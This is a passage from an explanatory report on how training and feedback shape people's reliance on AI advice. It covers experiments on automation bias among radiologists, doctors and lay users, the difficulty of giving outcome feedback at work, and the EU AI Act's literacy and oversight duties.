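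These gains were modest. Choosing the common colour 87% of the time instead of 78% raises expected accuracy from about 61% to 65%. The lesson applies only when users can't tell which recommendations are more likely to be wrong, so a hint to follow the AI every time would be bad advice for the vet with the blurred X-rays.

### Feedback on confidence

Feedback can also teach people about their own judgement before any advice is available. In Sieck and Arkes's third juror experiment, students saw a chart of their accuracy and confidence and answered questions about it before they could use the statistical equation. The chart gave feedback on their earlier judgements, but it also prepared them for a new stage of the task, as training does.

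In a separate check without the equation, the same exercise lowered average confidence from 75% to 71% but did not significantly change accuracy. Students therefore seem to have learned about their own limits, not about jurors. When the equation became available, students who had done the exercise agreed with it in 87% of cases, compared with 78% for the others.

Agreeing with the equation more often can explain almost all of the advantage in accuracy of the students who did the exercise (68% against 64%). Someone who followed the equation 78% of the time, without knowing when it was wrong, would be right in about 63% of cases. Following it 87% of the time would raise that to about 68%. Both figures are close to the actual results. The exercise probably got students to follow a better adviser more often without teaching them to spot its mistakes.

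In the second juror experiment, occasionally asking students about disagreements with the equation raised the share of later cases in which they looked at it from about 28% to 44%. Accuracy was still 67% or 68% in every group.

The questions may have helped people who wouldn't otherwise have used a statistical aid. Among students who didn't answer them, those with a more positive attitude to statistics looked at the equation more often, but attitude made almost no difference among students who did answer them.

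### Thinking exercises compared with feedback

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, compared feedback on confidence with two exercises, in which people either thought of the opposite of their answer or treated their judgement as a bet. Participants first made predictions without an AI, so that its advice couldn't affect their confidence. Feedback and thinking of the opposite both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. Thinking of the opposite took more mental effort, and people liked it less.

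The researchers measured how well confidence matched accuracy by grouping answers with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. This can reveal errors that an overall comparison hides. Suppose someone gives 20 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, then gives 20 with 60% confidence and gets 80% right. Overall confidence and accuracy both average 75%, so comparing them shows no error, but the average gap across the two groups is 20 points. This person would reject good advice in the first group because of overconfidence and accept bad advice in the second because of underconfidence.

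In another study with AI advice, correcting people's confidence reduced under-reliance and improved their performance, but it didn't reduce over-reliance. If over-reliance stayed the same, people must have become better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, but even a small rise in over-reliance would weaken that conclusion.

In a meal-planning experiment, Chen and colleagues found that questions from the AI helped people more than a chart of their performance did. People who answered the questions became more likely to follow correct advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. Those who saw the chart did slightly worse on this measure, though not significantly. But a significant change in only one group doesn't prove that the two groups differ, especially when they are this small.

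### Knowing better and still refusing

Some people may reject an algorithm even when they know it is better. A few students in the dot experiments said they had wanted to compete with the algorithm. Others may have wanted to improve their own skill or avoid the one-second wait. Neither practice nor feedback about accuracy would change these reasons.

Human factors researchers say people make an appraisal error when they misjudge whether they or the machine would do better, and an intent error when they judge this correctly but choose the worse option anyway. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce crossed feedback with scenario training in a 2007 experiment on both kinds of error. Combining the two makes sense because feedback can correct a misjudgement, but someone who already knows the machine is better needs a reason to act on that knowledge.

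Competition with the machine is one possible cause of intent errors. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, call this the John Henry effect, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. They expected people to be less willing to use automation the more they had invested in doing well without it. If that is right, long practice without automation could both encourage and discourage its use, since practice shows people their limits but also gives them a stake in their own performance.

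Biswas and colleagues similarly distinguish three ways feedback about AI can fail. It may not change people's reported beliefs about the AI, may change them too little, or may change them without affecting reliance. When beliefs don't change, the researchers suggest giving users running summaries or prompts to reflect. When beliefs change but reliance doesn't, users may need help turning what they know into a decision. Experimenters can't distinguish these failures if they record only reliance.

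### Is one approach better?

The experiments below compare or combine ways of teaching people how much to rely on a rule or an algorithm.

| Experiment | What varied | What people could learn | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving dots, 162 students | Practice on hard images; block scores | Their accuracy on each kind of image | Practice raised requests on hard images from 30% to 40%; scores had no overall effect |
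| Moving dots, 65 students | A hint, repeated as a calculation after each block | The best policy and what they lost by ignoring it | No significant change in requests or accuracy |
| Davis and Kottemann, 157 people | Comparative feedback; a description of the rule's benefits | How much better the rule was | Feedback raised use and performance; the description improved performance only without feedback |
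| Newell and colleagues, 100 students | A hint; the result of each roll | The best strategy, but nothing new about the odds | The hint helped early and feedback helped late |
| Sieck and Arkes, 75 students | A chart of accuracy and confidence, with questions | How overconfident they were | Agreement with the equation rose from 78% to 87% |

Neither training nor feedback was consistently better across these experiments. Practice on hard images worked better than block scores in the dot experiment, while comparative feedback worked better than a description in the production task. In both cases, the more successful method gave people information about their own performance they would otherwise have lacked.

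Most of the comparisons also vary something besides timing. Students who practised on hard images had twice as many practice trials as the others, so separating the content of practice from its amount would require a group that practised on 160 easy images. Their practice also included feedback after every answer, so the experiment shows the value of feedback on hard cases before the task, not the value of training without feedback.

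The hint in the next experiment combined an instruction before the task with a calculation after every block, so even a significant effect wouldn't have shown which of the two caused it. In the die experiments, the hint described a strategy and the feedback showed results, so they differed in content as well as timing.

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) illustrates the same problem in research on AI advice. Participants in both of its experiments began with ten tasks in which they recognised cities with an AI's help. In the first experiment, they got no feedback. In the second, they learned whether each answer was right, saw overall accuracy scores, and read whether the AI tended to be too confident, not confident enough, or neither. Any difference between the experiments could come from any one of these additions or a combination of them.

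A fair comparison of training and feedback would give two groups the same cases, scores and explanations, one group before the task and the other during it. A third group would get none of this. All three groups would then complete a final block without feedback, including some cases where the AI is better than they are and some where it is worse. If people varied as much as the students in the dot experiment, each group would need about 115 people for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in requests for advice.

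Such an experiment could also show whether training changes what people learn from later feedback. In *Training and AI Aversion*, trained experts reacted more strongly than untrained people to seeing the AI do better or worse than they did, so the combined effect of training and feedback may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

Results from the final block alone wouldn't show which method to use, because people who learn from feedback make real decisions while they are still learning. Suppose both methods eventually raise a vet's accuracy from 70% to 75%, but the vet needs 200 cases to learn. Practicing on old X-rays with known answers would prevent up to ten wrong readings of real patients, but the vet would need time to go through them.

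## Training and feedback for professionals at work

Most participants in the experiments on training and feedback were students or people recruited online, and a wrong answer cost them a small bonus at most. Professionals know their work better, have more at stake and may use the same tool for years. They may also have had training in using AI, which is separate from training in the job itself. A radiologist can have 15 years of experience with mammograms and no instruction in working with an AI.

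### Ten correct suggestions, then errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Each suggestion was a category from BI-RADS, the standard system for classifying mammogram findings. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
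|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Their experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, they gave the correct category more than twice as often as the inexperienced group. For the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy works out to about 62%, compared with the 70% they would have achieved by copying every suggestion.

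The study can't isolate the effect of an initial run of good advice because all 27 radiologists saw the same ten correct suggestions first. They might have done just as badly if errors had appeared from the start. Testing this would require a second group whose first ten suggestions included some wrong ones.

In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) gave 38 hospital residents eight written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis that didn't come from an AI. The residents had 75 seconds per case to agree or disagree. Half saw four correct suggestions and then four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. The researchers expected residents to accept more wrong suggestions after a run of correct ones.

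Residents who saw the correct suggestions first didn't accept more of the wrong ones. Judging by their scores, they accepted 37% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 46% among residents who saw the wrong ones first, and the order had no significant effect on overall scores. (The paper's text gives the share of wrong suggestions accepted as 52%, which doesn't match its own scores.) Both groups accepted about 80% of the correct suggestions. But the first run was only four cases long, and the residents didn't learn the correct diagnoses as they went, so some may not have noticed that the early suggestions were good.

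The drop in accuracy in Dratsch's study is also hard to interpret because the radiologists never read mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If the inexperienced group would have read half of the mammograms correctly on their own, good suggestions helped them about as much as bad ones hurt, but if they would have read 80% correctly, the whole drop came from the bad suggestions. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far higher than that of tools in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The study shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it does not measure how often this happens in a clinic.

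An AI can also mislead people by missing something. In an eye-tracking study Sánchez describes, ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, versus 71% for the same cases without AI. This study did measure unaided performance, though it was small and deliberately included many AI errors. The result resembles the missed alarms in Bahner's spacecraft simulation.

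### Experience in the job

Other studies suggest that experience helps professionals resist wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, more senior residents were much less susceptible to wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. The paper's term for this factor, "training level", refers to seniority in radiology, not training in AI. The researchers want larger studies to confirm the result.

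Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, studied 21 clinicians with no formal education in AI. The clinicians read children's medical records, and for half the cases an AI underlined relevant behaviour and suggested whether the child was autistic. When the AI was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. When the AI was right, trainees were right 69% of the time and fully trained clinicians 56%.

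This apparently large benefit of experience rests on very few decisions, since the percentages imply that trainees made only four with wrong advice and trained clinicians only six. The trained clinicians also did no better with right advice than with wrong advice, so they may have largely ignored the AI. That would protect them from its errors but also deprive them of its help.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 47 experienced, professionally trained tutors rejected more good advice from an AI than 48 people recruited online did. Everyone took a short lesson on praising students effectively, for example by mentioning a student's effort instead of just saying "good job". They then judged whether tutors' responses met this standard, in one round of 20 without AI and several more with it. The AI was right on 80% of responses. The researchers made its first five suggestions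 in each round correct so that early errors wouldn't put people off.

The table compares the round without AI with the round in which people saw only the AI's verdict and no explanation. In the columns for the round without AI, "matched" means people gave the same answer as the AI without having seen the AI's answer.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Lay people, no AI | Lay people, with AI |
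|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI when it was right | 75% | 79% | 78% | 87% |
| Matched the AI when it was wrong | 52% | 66% | 54% | 76% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 23 | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Correct | 70% | 70% | 71% | 74% |

The researchers describe this as under-reliance by experts and over-reliance by novices. The tutors followed the AI less, but they were about as bad as the lay people at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. In both groups, seeing the AI's verdict raised agreement with it more when it was wrong than when it was right. The lay people scored higher because they followed the AI more often. Either group would have scored 80% by following it every time.

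Despite their job title, the tutors weren't experts in a strong sense, either. They were 22 years old on average, and without AI they were no more accurate than the lay people, so they had no better judgement to justify overruling the AI. The lay people averaged 39, so age or the way the researchers recruited each group could also explain the difference.

### Doctors trained to use AI

Dratsch suggests teaching users how an AI system reasons, showing them how confident it is, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing such instruction, in a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's answers critically.

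Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the chatbot ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, while the rest received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. Three doctors who didn't know which group a participant was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

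Doctors who received unchanged recommendations scored 85% on average, and those whose recommendations contained errors in three cases scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the drop on them was about twice as large.

The course didn't make the doctors immune, but the trial can't show whether it helped them because, as Sánchez points out, all of the participants had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 28 points, in which case the course halved the damage, or the same 14, in which case it did nothing. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan, has the same gap because it trained all of them before randomly assigning access to a chatbot.

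A course in critical evaluation may not help doctors recognise a mistake in a particular case, because that takes medical knowledge. General warnings similarly did little for lay people.

Teachers have begun to combine instruction with practice. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed. They could tell that it had affected their answers, but apparently not whether it had helped. There was no comparison group without the lecture, so its effect on these results is unknown. The researchers recommend that teachers go over the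 case with students afterwards, which would provide the feedback that the exercise lacked.

In another trial, reported in EndoAI (2026), Teng and colleagues randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive no explanations, correct AI explanations or misleading ones while they answered 25 exam questions. This design can measure how much misleading explanations harm students, but not whether seeing them in training protects students later.

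*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) recommends simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice. Bahner's team similarly built failures into operator training. A proper test would randomly assign some clinicians to these simulations and others to the same number of cases without errors. Both groups would later need to face right and wrong advice, because a simulation full of errors could teach clinicians to reject the AI's advice even when it is right.

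### When "right advice" is hard to define

All of these studies assume that each case has a correct answer and that the AI is designed to give it. In much professional work, the AI predicts something that only partly overlaps with the professional's goal. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami et al., 2023) examined this problem in child maltreatment screening, where workers decide which reports to investigate.

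Suppose a model predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, but a worker wants to know whether the child is in danger now and whether an investigation would help. A child in danger today may later live safely with a grandparent and never enter foster care. The model's low score would then be accurate, but following it would still be a bad decision.

Kawakami's team therefore proposes a different standard, critical use, in which a person weighs the AI's prediction against relevant knowledge that the AI doesn't have. In this task, that knowledge came from written accounts of each family's situation, which the model couldn't read.

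In a randomised online experiment, the team let novices practise many AI-assisted screening decisions quickly and without consequences for real families. The novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. The novices' explanations showed that they used the written accounts to decide when to rely on the AI.

This is one of the few experiments in which practice seems to have changed both when and how much people rely on an AI. But people who come to resemble experienced workers do not necessarily make good decisions. If experienced workers misjudge some kinds of family, successful training would pass on the same mistakes. Critical use describes how someone reaches a decision, so researchers still need a way to find out whether the decisions help children.

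Feedback can also mislead users when the AI's target differs from their goal. Sánchez describes an audit of an algorithm that US health providers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less is spent on Black patients who are equally ill, it missed many of them. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

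The algorithm was accurate at the task its designers had set. Monthly reports comparing its predictions with patients' later costs would have encouraged users to rely on it.

### Why live feedback is hard to give at work

Professionals at work may wait months to learn whether a decision was right, whereas a computer in an experiment can show them the answer a second later. For example, a cancer missed at screening may be discovered only when the patient develops symptoms before the next screening round. Sánchez reports that a large Swedish trial found such cancers in 1.55 of every 1,000 women whose mammograms were read with AI support, and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard reading. At those rates, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms in a year could learn from only eight or nine of these cases, long after forgetting the images.

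Professionals never see the outcomes of many of their choices. For example, a vet might use an AI to look for tumours on X-rays, always follow their own judgement when the AI disagrees, and take a biopsy only when they suspect a tumour themselves. Over a year, the vet and the AI might disagree about 100 dogs.

| | Dogs | Biopsy | Had a tumour | Vet right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the vet suspects a tumour | 40 | Yes | 24 | 24 | 16 |
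| Only the AI suspects a tumour | 60 | No | 42 | 18 | 42 |
| All disagreements | 100 | | 66 | 42 | 58 |

In the 40 disagreements checked by biopsy, the vet was right 24 times, or 60%. Across all 100 disagreements, however, the AI was right 58 times. The vet never learns about most of the AI's correct calls because those dogs go home without a biopsy.

Unlike bad luck in a short practice stage, this bias doesn't shrink as cases accumulate. After ten years, the vet would have 400 biopsy results that supported the wrong conclusion, and would be far more confident in it. The vet's practice could correct for this by following up a random sample of the dogs that only the AI had flagged. If it checked 20 of the 60 and found 14 tumours, the vet could estimate that about 42 of the 60 had tumours. Those checks would cost money and might subject some healthy dogs to an unnecessary procedure.

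Research on real AI use is also harder to interpret when outcomes are known only for selected cases. In Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues' *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, an AI read screening mammograms alongside radiologists, and a consensus discussion determined which women were recalled for more tests. Women flagged by the AI were less likely to be recalled than women flagged by a radiologist, but those who were recalled were more likely to have cancer. Murphy, in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, takes these results as a sign that radiologists trust the AI less.

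This could be under-reliance in the care of real patients, but AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes a caution that the images the AI flagged may have contained less obvious signs of cancer. The higher cancer rate doesn't settle the question either, because if the radiologists recalled only the women with the most convincing AI flags, cancer would be more common among those women even if the AI's flags were no better overall than a radiologist's. To know whether the radiologists rejected good advice, researchers would have to find out how many of the women who weren't recalled had cancer.

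A decision can also change the outcome used to judge the AI's advice. Suppose an AI warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the doctor gives antibiotics at once. If the patient recovers quickly, the warning may look like a false alarm, even though the antibiotics may have prevented the sepsis. In child welfare, by contrast, a high risk score may prompt an investigation that leads to foster care, which then counts as evidence that the score was right.

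Finally, a workplace that shows the AI's advice on every case no longer collects the unaided answers that comparative feedback needs. Old scores may not be a good substitute. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced an AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards. Changes in the patients or the season could explain the drop. If the doctors' skill did decline, though, comparing the AI with their earlier record would lead them to overrule it too often.

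### Returning results to users

Some of these problems are easier for an organisation to solve than for an individual. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial sepsis warning system before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. As Sánchez notes, doctors see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a system's accuracy across a whole population.

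The published figures imply that, in every 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The system gave a warning for 22 of them and for about 160 patients who didn't have it. A doctor who responded to every alert would soon notice the false alarms, but the 44 missed cases triggered no alert. That doctor might conclude that the system warned too readily, without realising that it also missed most sepsis cases. An audit can reveal both problems, but this one didn't measure whether doctors changed their behaviour when they learned the results.

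Tools can also collect feedback from professionals without giving them any. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists said that being able to mark an AI's findings as correct or incorrect was a "must-have". They were especially bothered by repeated false alarms from obvious things like heart-monitor wires. Such reports could help developers improve the AI, but they can't teach radiologists about the errors they miss, because radiologists can report only the errors they recognise.

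Sánchez proposes that health services evaluate two possible safety indicators: how often clinicians overrule the AI, and how well they perform without it. The first shows only how much clinicians rely on the AI. A more useful report to clinicians would follow up a random sample of disagreements, including those where nobody ordered further tests, and give separate results for each kind of case. It would also need to combine enough cases that one memorable error didn't dominate, since the trained experts in *Training and AI Aversion* reacted especially strongly to an AI's performance.

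Studies of AI in healthcare have measured immediate performance more than what users learn over time. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* and found that most judged success by short-term task results, not by outcomes for patients or health systems. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on users' self-reports, which are weak evidence about reliance. In Jones's experiments, students who received no feedback kept following a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row, so professionals may also not notice that they need feedback.

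### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act deals with training more directly than with feedback. As adopted in 2024, it requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have enough AI literacy. This duty, which began to apply in February 2025, covers the knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way but doesn't prescribe a particular course or test.

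The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical tools. Strong and colleagues note that developers must design these systems so that people can monitor them effectively and intervene. The 2024 text also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The design must help overseers stay aware that they may rely on the system too much.

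In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the literacy duty on organisations with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. It also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The duties and dates now in force may therefore differ from those in the 2024 text.

The 2024 text also requires organisations to monitor high-risk systems and report serious problems to the provider and the authorities, but it does not require anyone to tell individual overseers how their decisions turned out. A hospital could meet its training duty with a course like the one Qazi's doctors took, without finding out whether its staff reject the recommendations they should.
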